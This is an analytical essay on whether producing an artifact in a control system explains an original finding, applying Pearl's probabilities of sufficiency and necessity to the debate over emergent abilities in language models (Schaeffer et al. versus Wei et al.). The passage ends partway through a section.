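# Does Reproducing an Artifact Explain the Original Finding? Sufficiency and Actual Causation in Arguments about Neural Networks

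## The form of the argument and the causal question behind it

In experimental science, an artifact is an appearance in the data that comes from the method of measurement or analysis rather than from the property researchers take it to reveal. Disputes about artifacts are common in the study of neural networks, the computer programs behind AI, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A researcher reports a striking property of a network. A critic then produces the same appearance in a system that nobody believes has the property, and concludes that the original finding was an artifact too. Critics have argued this way about sudden jumps in the abilities of language models, about heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on, and about concepts that researchers report finding in a network's internal activity. This conclusion goes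 further than the demonstration. However closely the critic reproduces the appearance, this shows only that it can arise without the property, not that it did so in the original case.

The original observation is the finding that the critic wants to explain away. The control setting is the system believed to lack the property, and creation means producing the appearance of the property there by introducing the suspected artifact. The control is often a null model, a comparison system that researchers set up to lack the property. Examples include the same network with random weights and, in neuroscience, the dead salmon whose brain scan showed apparent activity.

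### Where the inference breaks

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In a control setting without the property, the artifact produces a certain appearance.
2. The original observation shows the same appearance.
3. So the artifact explains the original observation.

Steps 1 and 2 are usually both true in good studies, though step 1 depends on the control really lacking the property, which is sometimes open to doubt. But step 3 does not follow from them. If a forger has made a disc that looks just like a shilling, and this coin looks just like a shilling, that doesn't show the forger made this coin.

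An invented example shows what is missing. A weather station's record shows a warming trend of one degree. A critic puts a heater beside a thermometer in a laboratory, turns it up a little every month, and gets a record of the same shape. To explain the station's trend this way, the critic needs to know that there was a heater near the station's thermometer and that it was strong enough at that distance, since a heater twenty metres away may add a hundredth of a degree. The critic also needs to know that the record would have been flat without the heater, and that the heater accounts for the whole trend. If it contributed 0.3 of a degree, the record contains an artifact, but the other 0.7 of a degree of warming still needs an explanation. The laboratory demonstration establishes none of these four points, because it took place away from the station.

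If the only reason for believing in the property was that nothing else could produce the appearance, then creating the appearance with an artifact removes that reason, and whoever reported the property needs to give a better one. But this does not in itself give us a reason to believe that the artifact produced the original finding.

Ryle (1954) used counterfeit coins in an earlier argument that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Dilemmas*, he was answering thinkers who reason that because our senses sometimes deceive us, they may always do so. He replied that a citizen of a country with a coinage might suspect any particular coin but could not suppose that all coins are counterfeit, because there would then be no answer to what they were counterfeits of. The objection to step 3 concerns the evidence about a single coin, so it does not depend on Ryle's claim about what it makes sense to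 suppose of all coins.

He may well be wrong. Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, replied that art historians might discover that Vermeer painted none of the "Vermeers". "All Vermeers are false" would then be a correct description, because we could still contrast genuine and false in other cases. Grant also argued that the coin analogy begs the question against Descartes, who thought that reason gives us knowledge of material things that we could use to show that the senses are deceptive. If Grant is right about the Vermeers, every finding in a class can be an artifact, and a researcher cannot defend a property by asking what the artifacts are counterfeits of.

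### Sufficiency and necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has supplied a more exact way to state the gap. He distinguished the probability that a cause suffices for an effect from the probability that it was necessary for it, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can pin down either. Let X record whether the suspected artifact is present (x) or absent (x'), and let Y record whether the appearance is there (y) or not (y'). Write Y_x for the value that Y would take if someone set X to x. The probability of sufficiency is

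PS = P(Y_x = y | X = x', Y = y').

In words: take the cases that have neither the artifact nor the appearance, and ask how probable it is that introducing the artifact would have brought the appearance about. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y_x' = y' | X = x, Y = y).

*Sufficiency* concerns what the artifact can do. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that, in cases with both the artifact and the appearance, the appearance would have been absent if the artifact had been absent. Epidemiologists need this quantity when they ask whether a patient's illness is attributable to an exposure, and *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) describes PN in those terms.

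A creation experiment introduces the artifact into a control that has neither the artifact nor the appearance, so it provides evidence about the probability of sufficiency (PS) in the population of control settings. The dispute about the original observation starts from a case in which the appearance has already occurred, as has the artifact if the critic is right. It concerns the probability of necessity (PN) in the population of systems like the original. Applying the experiment to the dispute therefore requires two inferences, one from PS to PN and one from control settings to systems like the original.

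The gap between the quantities remains even if the population is the same. Tian and Pearl derive the tightest limits that data can put on PS and PN without assumptions about the mechanism. Suppose one knows how often artifact and appearance occur together as things stand, and also has experimental results. Then PN is at least

[P(y) − P(Y_x' = y)] / P(x, y),

or zero if that comes out negative. P(y) is how often the appearance turns up as things stand; P(Y_x' = y) is how often it would turn up if someone removed the artifact from every case; and P(x, y) is the share of cases that have both. The upper limit on PN likewise contains the rate after removal. Neither limit contains P(Y_x = y), the rate at which the appearance turns up when someone introduces the artifact. That number enters only the limits on PS. A critic can repeat a creation experiment a thousand times with perfect success and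 leave the limits on PN exactly where they were.

Elimination does move them. This means removing the suspected artifact from the original case, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the appearance goes away.

Plain frequencies are enough to bound PN if there is no confounding, that is, if the cases with the artifact do not differ from the rest in how they would respond to its presence or absence. PN is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of the appearance among cases with the artifact divided by the rate among cases without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before they assign legal responsibility, which guarantees a PN above one half. In the weather example, suppose that 95 in 100 stations with a heater nearby show the trend, and so do 90 in 100 stations without one. The relative risk is about 1.06, and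 Tian and Pearl's formulas put PN between roughly 0.05 and 0.11. In laboratory rooms the rates might be 95 and 5 in 100, which makes PS at least about 0.95. The heater therefore nearly always suffices in the laboratory, even though it rarely made the difference in the field. PN is also high in the laboratory, because almost nothing else in the room could warm the thermometer, whereas other things can produce the trend in the field.

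Getting a single value for PN rather than a range requires a further assumption. The usual one is monotonicity, which means that introducing the artifact never removes an appearance that would otherwise have been there. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) estimates PN and PS by assuming either monotonicity or conditional independence, and warns that both assumptions may fail in practice. Monotonicity could fail for measurement artifacts because a coarse scale can make a gentle slope look like a step, but can also hide a small step that was really there.

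Researchers who study neural networks have one advantage over epidemiologists, who cannot rerun a patient's life without the exposure and so have to work from rates. If the suspected artifact lies in the scoring, researchers can score the original outputs a different way and compare the same case with and without the artifact. If it lies in the training, they have to retrain the network, which may change other things too.

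### What elimination can miss

PN still does not capture actual causation, meaning what in fact produced the appearance in a particular case. The two can differ when more than one cause is present. Suppose the station's thermometer cannot read above 40 degrees, and on a hot afternoon either the heater or the sun alone would have pushed it to 40. The reading then stays at 40 if only the heater or only the sun is removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a test that removes one cause at a time detects no effect from either.

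In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. Suppose a second heater comes on only when the air around the thermometer cools. If the first heater is switched off, the second takes over and the reading hardly changes, even though the first heater alone produced the original reading.

Even if an appearance survives a change of measure, the old measure may not have been harmless. The network may have the property while the old measure would have produced the appearance without it, and in that case "real" and "artifact" are not mutually exclusive. To find out, researchers have to test systems with and without the property under both measures. Many will be content to learn that the property is real, which is generally what they wanted to know.

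Elimination can also mislead in the other direction. Replacing the station's thermometer with one that reads in steps of five degrees would make the one-degree trend vanish, with or without the heater, because the new instrument is too coarse to detect the warming. The same thing could happen whenever an effect disappears after a change of measure. The obvious precaution is to try the new measure on a case where the property is known to be present at about the size in dispute.

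The clause "with all else held fixed" may also be hard to satisfy. Craver, in *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail*, an essay on the tools neuroscientists use to intervene in the brain, remarks that no real intervention is ideal and that an ideal one is often impossible in practice. Colaço (2024), in *When remediating one artifact results in another*, examines a case from functional neuroimaging in which correcting one artifact appears to have caused another. He argues that a correction changes the experimental arrangement, and that the parts of the arrangement may not be separable enough for anyone to alter one without affecting the others. If so, a researcher who removes a suspected artifact and finds that the appearance is gone cannot assume that removing the artifact was the cause.

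An example from psychology shows how hard this can be to sort out. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, recounts a 1988 experiment in which Strack and colleagues asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which works the muscles of a smile, or with their lips. The people who used their teeth found the cartoons slightly funnier. In 2016 a group of researchers ran a closely matched protocol in 17 laboratories and found no such effect, which cast doubt on the original finding. But in the new protocol, unlike the original, the experimenters told the participants that a camera was filming them. Noah and colleagues (2018) then ran the experiment with and without that announcement, and found the effect only without it. Feest argues that an effect can be real and yet occur only in very specific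 circumstances, so a failure to reproduce it does not disprove the phenomenon. She doesn't claim that this settles whether the smile effect is real.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Creation and elimination can still provide evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how strongly one should have expected the result under each hypothesis. Some made-up figures for the weather station illustrate how much creation and elimination can differ in strength.

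We can start with even odds that the heater produced the station's trend (artifact) or that the climate did (real). If the trend is an artifact, the critic's laboratory demonstration should almost always succeed, say with probability 0.99. If the trend is real, the demonstration should still succeed with probability 0.90, because a heater warms a thermometer whatever the climate is doing. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds of an artifact by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which raises its probability only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

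Now suppose someone removes the heater from the station itself, and the trend disappears from the new readings. Say the probability of this is 0.95 if the trend was an artifact and 0.20 if it was real, because the new run of readings might be short or the instrument insensitive. The ratio is 4.75, which raises the odds of an artifact to about 5.2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.84. If the trend had stayed, the probability would have dropped to about 0.06.

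Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the two results are independent given each hypothesis. Someone who already knew whether the trend was real should learn nothing about the result of the elimination experiment from the result of the creation experiment. A fault common to both experiments, such as one bad batch of thermometers, would make the results dependent.

The result depends mostly on two of the figures. One is 0.20, the probability that the trend would vanish even if it were real. If the replacement instrument were so coarse that this probability rose to 0.60, the same two successes would leave the probability of an artifact at only about 0.64. Elimination is weak evidence when the measure is too coarse to detect a real trend reliably, much as an easy control weakens the evidence from creation.

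The other is the 0.90, which suits heaters because everyone knows they can warm thermometers. Suppose instead that the critic proposes a mechanism that hardly anybody thought could produce such a record, so that a success had a probability of 0.10 if the trend was real. The demonstration alone would then raise even odds to a probability of about 0.91, and the critic would have a serious case without visiting the station. So creation can sometimes support an artifact explanation. If the critic tried many settings until one gave the right curve, the probability of success if the trend was real should be set close to 0.90, since with enough settings almost anything can produce a curve of the right shape. A critic who took the settings from the original study and fixed them in advance can claim more, because the demonstration then also tests whether the artifact was strong enough under the original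 conditions.

If a critic tries the obvious artifact and cannot reproduce the appearance with it, that failure is considerably better evidence about the original than a success would have been. With the first set of figures, failure has a probability of 0.01 if the trend was an artifact and 0.10 if it was real, so it lowers the probability of an artifact from 0.50 to about 0.09.

### What an artifact verdict amounts to

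Even if the probability is high enough for everyone to accept that the original observation was an artifact, it is not obvious what they have accepted. *Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts* (Moore, 2022) reports that Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition of "artifact" in the philosophy of science and found none. Dan-Cohen had been doing fieldwork in a Princeton laboratory where two synthetic biologists struggled for months to persuade peer reviewers that their main result was genuine. One reviewer called it an artifact, and the biologists replied that the reviewer had misunderstood what an artifact is.

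Craver and Dan-Cohen's account of artifacts has a causal component and a pragmatic one. An experiment depends on a causal chain that runs from the thing under study to the data. An artifact occurs when a deviant causal process enters that chain and disrupts the regular relationship between what researchers observe and what they want to learn about. Which processes count as deviant depends on what the researchers want to learn. Moore gives Craver and Dan-Cohen's example of a sonogram in which kidney stones show up as sparkles. The sparkles are an artifact for an anatomist, because nothing in the kidney sparkles, but for a physician they are a useful sign that something is scattering the sound waves in a distinctive way.

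The causal component supports the objection to step 3. The original finding is an artifact only if a deviant process entered the chain that led to the original data, and finding such a process in the chain that led to the control data doesn't establish that. The pragmatic component implies that two researchers can agree on every fact about a measurement and still disagree about whether it shows an artifact, because they are asking different questions about it. Some of the dispute over emergent abilities, which language models are supposed to acquire abruptly as they grow, is arguably of this kind.

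For Feest, an artifact is the conclusion of an unsound inference. She treats any experimental result as inferred from data under background assumptions, which she sorts under three "challenges": the manipulation has to affect the variable that the researchers meant to affect and no other, the measurement has to measure what they think it measures, and no additional confounder may distort the data. Her schema is as follows: if manipulation A yields data B, then result X follows, provided that the experimenters have met all three challenges; they have met them; they did A and observed B; therefore X. An artifact results when the researchers believe that they have met the challenges but haven't.

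Her example is the mesosome, a structure in bacteria that biochemists saw under the electron microscope and for some years took to be a previously unknown organelle. Their sample preparation techniques had produced it. The structure was really on the slide, and the challenge they had failed was the measurement challenge. Feest thinks her account covers both components of Craver and Dan-Cohen's, and the two accounts agree about most cases. She also uses a separate name, "higher-order artifacts", for problematic conclusions that come from testing an ecologically implausible hypothesis, one that leaves out important features of the real subject. These can occur even when the data are perfectly reliable for the hypothesis under test.

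Her wording makes clear that an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, a point often obscured in disputes about artifacts. If critics show that one of the original study's background assumptions was false, they remove that study's support for the property, but the property may still exist. For example, the weather station may have had a heater beside it in a decade when the climate was warming. The stronger claim, that the property does not exist and that the artifact explains why it seemed to, is an error theory, like the one biologists eventually accepted about the mesosome. To establish an error theory, a critic who has already shown that the artifact was operating in the original study still has to look for the property with a measure that could have detected it, and fail to find it.

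## Emergent abilities: producing the jump and removing it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. Developers often build a family of models of different sizes to one design, measuring size by the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) or the amount of computation used in training. The average prediction error falls steadily as the models in a family get larger, but performance on a particular task doesn't always improve as steadily. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

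Arithmetic was among their examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero up to 68 billion. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and DeepMind Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. The first model to beat guessing was Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Wei later compiled a longer list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

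In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identified two features of emergent abilities: they seem to go from absent to present almost at once (sharpness), and nobody can tell in advance at what model size this will happen (unpredictability). Together, these features suggest that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. The paper argued that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The suspected artifact is therefore the scoring rule, and the disputed property is an abrupt change in what models do as they grow.

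### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from a simple model of how scores depend on size. Suppose that a model's average loss per token, the usual measure of its prediction error, falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. So the probability of getting one token right is

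p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the scorer gives a mark only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

A less strict measure is token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct answer, which is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

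| Probability of getting one token right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Token edit distance (5(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00032 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.05 |

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the edit distance falls by more than half, but exact match only reaches 17%. Most of the rise in exact match comes after that, when the model already gets most tokens right.

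A small test set makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. An accuracy of 0.00032 means about one correct answer in 3,125, so a test with 100 questions will show a score of exactly zero about 97 times out of 100. A researcher who sees that zero may conclude that the small model can't do the task at all. Some tests are smaller still: one of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed has only 32 questions. (BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests for language models that researchers contributed from many places.)

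The formula can be checked roughly against published numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports a sudden jump in accuracy on three-digit addition, from 1% with 6 billion parameters and 8% with 13 billion to 80% with 175 billion. According to the formula, minus the logarithm of accuracy should form a straight line against N when both axes are logarithmic, whatever the length of the answer. The line through the two smaller models, extended to 175 billion parameters, gives an accuracy of about 72%. This calculation was made in hindsight from three points, and it is sensitive to rounding. If the 1% was really 0.5% or 1.5%, the forecast becomes 81% or 63%. Still, a single power law can come close to producing figures that look like a break.

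In the formula, multiplying by L has the same effect as shrinking N, so a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve towards larger models without making it any steeper on a logarithmic axis. With the exponent implied by the two smaller models above, about −0.78, a model has to be about eight times larger to get five tokens right as often as one. In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda said that the jump is worse for longer sequences. If the power law holds, a longer sequence moves the jump to sizes at which researchers have only a few, widely spaced models. That fits another factor Schaeffer and colleagues list, that researchers had tested too few large models to see the shape of the curve.

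Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but defend it on the ground that the resulting curves qualitatively match the published ones. The error could still be large. If a model gets each digit right half the time, but either can do a given sum or can't, its five digits are all right or all wrong together. Exact match is then 0.5, not the 0.031 that independence predicts, and the scoring rule causes no distortion. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, and only data can show where. The derivation also treats the error rate as the same for every token, which they say is empirically false too.

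Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The usual metric, Multiple Choice Grade, gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a 0 into a 1, although the model has hardly changed. This explains a jump on one question, but a test score is an average over many questions, and it jumps only if a large share of them cross this threshold at about the same model size. In the simple mathematical model, the probability of a correct answer is the same for every question, so they all cross together. If real questions vary a lot in difficulty, they cross at different sizes and the average rises gradually. The theoretical case is therefore weaker for multiple-choice tests than for arithmetic.

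### Creating the jump in vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for control cases among networks that process images. As far as they knew, nobody had observed abrupt jumps in these networks' abilities.

Their main example uses autoencoders, networks that pass an image through a narrow layer and try to rebuild it from what gets through. They trained small autoencoders on CIFAR100, a collection of natural images. As they widened the narrow layer, the average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. They then defined a new score, the share of test images whose squared error is below a cutoff c. For some choices of c, including 0.003 and 0.004, the score stayed low for the smaller networks and then rose sharply.

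They also trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Accuracy on single images increased with model size. When they counted a sequence of images as correct only if the network classified every image in it correctly, accuracy appeared to jump, and they plot this for sequences of three images. In an appendix, they do the same with convolutional networks, an older design for images, on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network scores 1 only if it classifies all K digits correctly. They plot curves for K of 6, 8 and 10, and note that the jump is especially visible when one samples only a few model sizes.

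Miranda told AIhub that this work was like an interventional experiment, in which they changed one variable and showed that it caused the changes. That seems right for the vision networks. The networks were the same under both scores, so the scoring rule made the difference. How much this tells us about language models depends on how similar the two cases are.

The type of network is probably the least important difference, because the mechanism concerns how a score combines many small successes and should work the same way for digits, characters or words. The scoring rule matters more. The induced Omniglot curve appears next to a similar published curve for GPT-3 on MMLU, and the induced MNIST curve next to one for GPT-3 on a task called grounded conceptual mappings. But MMLU marks each multiple-choice question separately, and Wei and colleagues count grounded conceptual mappings as a classification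 task too. Neither test requires several correct answers in a row, so the artifact that produced the induced curves was absent from the originals. The originals could contain a different artifact, the all-or-nothing marking of each question, but the Omniglot and MNIST experiments don't test that one.

The autoencoders come closer, because the cutoff marks each image as a pass or a fail. They also show that many items can cross a cutoff at about the same network size, which the explanation for multiple-choice tests requires. However, the researchers chose the cutoff, and the effect appears only for some cutoffs, whereas nobody chose the passing line on MMLU to produce a jump.

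Another difference is that the MNIST digits are independent. They are separate test images, so the chance of getting all K right is the single-image accuracy raised to the power K. Tokens in an answer are not independent, so the control's design guarantees an assumption that is doubtful for language models.

A control also has to lack the property. Schaeffer and colleagues report that nobody had seen a jump in vision models in general, and Miranda told AIhub there was "sort of an implicit agreement" on the point. This absence of reports is weak evidence if vision researchers use smooth measures that might hide a jump. The creation experiments don't depend on it, because they also plotted a smooth measure for the same networks, and it showed no jump. Anyone who accepts that measure as a guide can accept that these networks lacked the property, but someone who thinks a smooth average can hide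 an abrupt change in what a network can do will have the same worry about the controls as about the language models.

A separate argument relies more heavily on the general premise. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes the lack of reported jumps in vision to vision researchers not using the harsh metrics that language researchers use. But the two fields also differ in their tasks, data and model sizes. If vision models really have no jumps, any of these differences could be the reason.

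### Removing the jump from language models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 language models available to outsiders in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance showed the familiar jump with size when the answer was four or five digits long. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance instead showed smooth improvement with size.

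This is a nearly ideal case of elimination, because only the scoring changed. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also predicted how the scores would depend on answer length, and found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with each extra digit while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is some evidence that, although errors in different digits were not independent, the dependence did not matter much here. If the digits had been right or wrong together, accuracy would hardly have depended on length.

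However, the experiment covers only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. A sudden change could occur within that gap even though the curve through the four points looks smooth.

Edit distance should have detected a real jump if the jump was large. If the chance of getting each digit right rose from 0.3 to 0.95 between two model sizes, the edit distance on a five-digit answer would drop from 3.5 to 0.25. A jump would be harder to see if the model already got most digits right. Suppose a model gets 80% of digits right by rough methods, then learns to carry properly and gets all of them right. Its edit distance drops only from 1 to 0, while exact match rises from 0.33 to 1. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, its answer is one edit from correct but off by 7,000.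 They also find the plotted edit-distance curves less smooth than described.

Schaeffer and colleagues then kept exact match and enlarged the test sets. Every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks. This counts against the claim that the small models lacked the ability altogether, which was part of the definition of emergence, but it does not remove the jump. The plot that shows smooth improvement has a logarithmic vertical axis, and Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. They are right, but the formula predicts the same steep rise, so the rise doesn't count against the explanation. The larger test sets show that the early zeros were an artifact of small samples, but flattening the remaining rise requires changing the measure.

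For models other than GPT-3, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results. It searched BIG-Bench for jumps using an "emergence score", which divides the range of performance across a model family by the typical change between one model size and the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergent ability. A high score only suggests emergence, so the paper also used Wei's hand-made annotations, in which emergent abilities appeared under 4 metrics. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two of them, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match.

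The 92% is a share of the jumps, so it doesn't show how often a jump depends on the metric. That requires the rate of jumps under these two metrics and the rate under all the others. If half of all BIG-Bench results use the two metrics, jumps are 11.5 times as common under them, and the relative-risk formula that Tian and Pearl use gives that at least 91% of the jumps under those metrics would have been absent under the others. If the two metrics account for 90% of all results, the ratio is only about 1.3 and the lower bound falls to 22%. The count of 5 metrics out of 39 has a similar problem. Several of the 39 have names like "gender minority stereotype score", which suggests that few tasks use them, and a metric used by few tasks has few chances to show a jump.

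Both calculations also assume no confounding, which is doubtful. People who design a test choose exact match when only a completely correct answer is useful, and the abilities those tests measure might really develop differently. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, since BIG-Bench often scores the same task by several metrics and the jumps did not appear under the others.

Berti and colleagues also criticise the threshold for counting a jump. By their account, a case needed an emergence score above 100, meaning that the typical step between neighbouring model sizes was less than a hundredth of the whole range. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. A threshold this strict could make jumps look rarer, and confined to fewer metrics, than they are. The hand annotations don't depend on the threshold,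 however, and they also show jumps concentrated in a few metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also mentions a possible artifact without testing it. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations might show a jump by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but its figures multiply to about 88,000, and fewer if most tasks don't use most metrics. Chance could explain a few isolated cases on small test sets, but it is a poor explanation for arithmetic, where GPT-3 and LaMDA both showed the pattern.

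LaMDA was the only other model that could be rescored directly, because its outputs are available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under Multiple Choice Grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct outcome, so small improvements change it. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, and say that one of them, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no emergence under the original metric either, which leaves two. The Brier score doesn't always remove jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports some in other models that remain under it.

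Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match can make many small gains look like a sudden ability, but they thought this explained the jumps only partly, at best, because classification tasks show jumps too. They also tried to remove the jump on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer. They applied every metric BIG-Bench provided, including some that give credit for partly correct text, and the jump remained under all of them.

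A measure that gives partial credit can still change sharply, so this may not contradict the GPT-3 result as directly as it seems to. BLEU, one such metric, compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four results. If no run of four words matches, the score is zero, however good the other three results are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which BLEU and another partial-credit metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, changed sharply when the error rate per token changed slightly. Wei and colleagues may therefore have replaced one harsh measure with another. Their list also included BLEURT, for which the simulations provide no such explanation.

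Another of Wei and colleagues' tests is harder to dismiss. They plotted LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, the smooth quantity the scoring explanation starts from, on six emergent tasks. On all six, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were no better than guessing. This supports the scoring explanation, since the flat scores concealed real progress. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had what they call an "elbow" at the model size where the score rose sharply. A scoring rule can't cause a bend in the loss. The bend may be an accident of a few model sizes, but if it is real, the scoring rule accounts for part of the jump and something in the models accounts for the rest.

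### How far the evidence reaches

The argument depends mostly on the rescoring of GPT-3. It is the only test in which new outputs were collected on a task with a well-known jump, only the measure was changed, and the jump disappeared. For long answers in two kinds of arithmetic, this is good evidence that the sharpness depended on exact match. The LaMDA result is of the same type and extends the conclusion to multiple-choice tests, but it rests on only about two tasks. The BIG-Bench survey makes it plausible that many other jumps depend on the metric too, but it compares tasks that may differ in more than their scoring.

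The vision experiments add much less evidence. If accuracy on a group of items is a power of the accuracy on a single item, the experiment on MNIST digits was almost certain to produce a jump, whether or not language models have real ones. The result therefore hardly changes the odds that the jumps in language models are an artifact, as with the heater in the laboratory.

The experiments do remove one reason for believing in emergence. They produce a flat line followed by a steep rise in an autoencoder with a single hidden layer, so that shape alone can't prove a sudden change, as some readers may have thought it did. The controls also show that such curves don't require large models or human language.

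Much of the original claim remained untested. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so outsiders could not collect their outputs and rescore them. Some of the best-known jumps came from these models, including PaLM's on Word in Context and Gopher's on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Outsiders could query GPT-3, but the experiments on it covered only arithmetic and not MMLU.

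Whether even the arithmetic jump is an artifact depends on what one wants to know, as Craver and Dan-Cohen's account would suggest. Exact match misleads someone asking whether the models changed abruptly inside. But a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the jump accurately describes how useful the models are to someone who needs correct sums. In 2026 slides on the paper, members of Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group doubted that many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of single-token probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds.

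In the published version, they accept that language models may have emergent abilities and claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages induced by researcher analyses". They also allow that the power law itself might have a break, in which case some jumps would be real and others the result of scoring. An earlier preprint went further and called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The final version changed this to "possibly responsible for some", which is the wording the evidence supports.

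Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford HAI in May 2023 that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The rescoring shows that a smoother measure of the same outputs improves steadily. That doesn't establish that we could see a dangerous ability coming, because we would also need to know what level of the smooth measure corresponds to the ability before any model reaches it.

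## Emergent abilities: the reply that the jump is real, and may be predictable

Researchers who believe in emergent abilities have answered Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in three ways. Some argue that exact match measures what people want from a model, so a jump in it is real even if another score rises smoothly. Others argue that certain jumps remain even under a smooth score. Others accept that something smooth underlies the jump and try to use it to predict when the jump will come. If they succeed, they must give up the original claim that nobody can tell in advance when an ability will appear, but they can still hold that models go from failing at a task to managing it over a narrow range of sizes.

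### When only the right answer will do

Wei's 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, where the only correct answer is 38. Wei allowed that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he saw no use in giving it partial credit and thought any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. He also wanted benchmarks to report the number that matters, because researchers work to raise whatever number is reported.

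The jump is therefore real for someone who needs correct sums. Schaeffer and colleagues asked instead whether the model itself changes abruptly as it grows, so both sides can be right about GPT-3's arithmetic.

Wei's example supports less than it may seem to, though, because how often a model answers 38 is also a matter of degree. The exact-match rate may rise steeply as models grow, but there is no size at which the ability suddenly appears.

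Wei largely accepts this. Critics had argued that a model with 1,000,001 parameters could hardly be much better than one with 1,000,000, so accuracy must rise continuously if one trains models at enough sizes. He called this reasonable in theory, but found it notable that accuracy stays flat and then rises, because nobody who extrapolates the flat stretch will expect the rise. He said that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but could not predict certain behaviours even from models with half the compute.

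So the argument depends mostly on unpredictability. Wei wrote that a smoother "surrogate" metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the metric they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His own group had found that loss improved among small models, but they had not been able to use that improvement to forecast the scores of large ones.

### Jumps that remain under a smooth measure

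Wei also denied that the curves are always smooth. One of his examples is a BIG-Bench task in which the model rewrites text in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Cross-entropy loss involves no all-or-nothing marking, yet on this task it has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei and colleagues had already reported this kink in 2022 as one of several "elbows" in LaMDA's loss curves, and the evidence for it comes from the same few model sizes.

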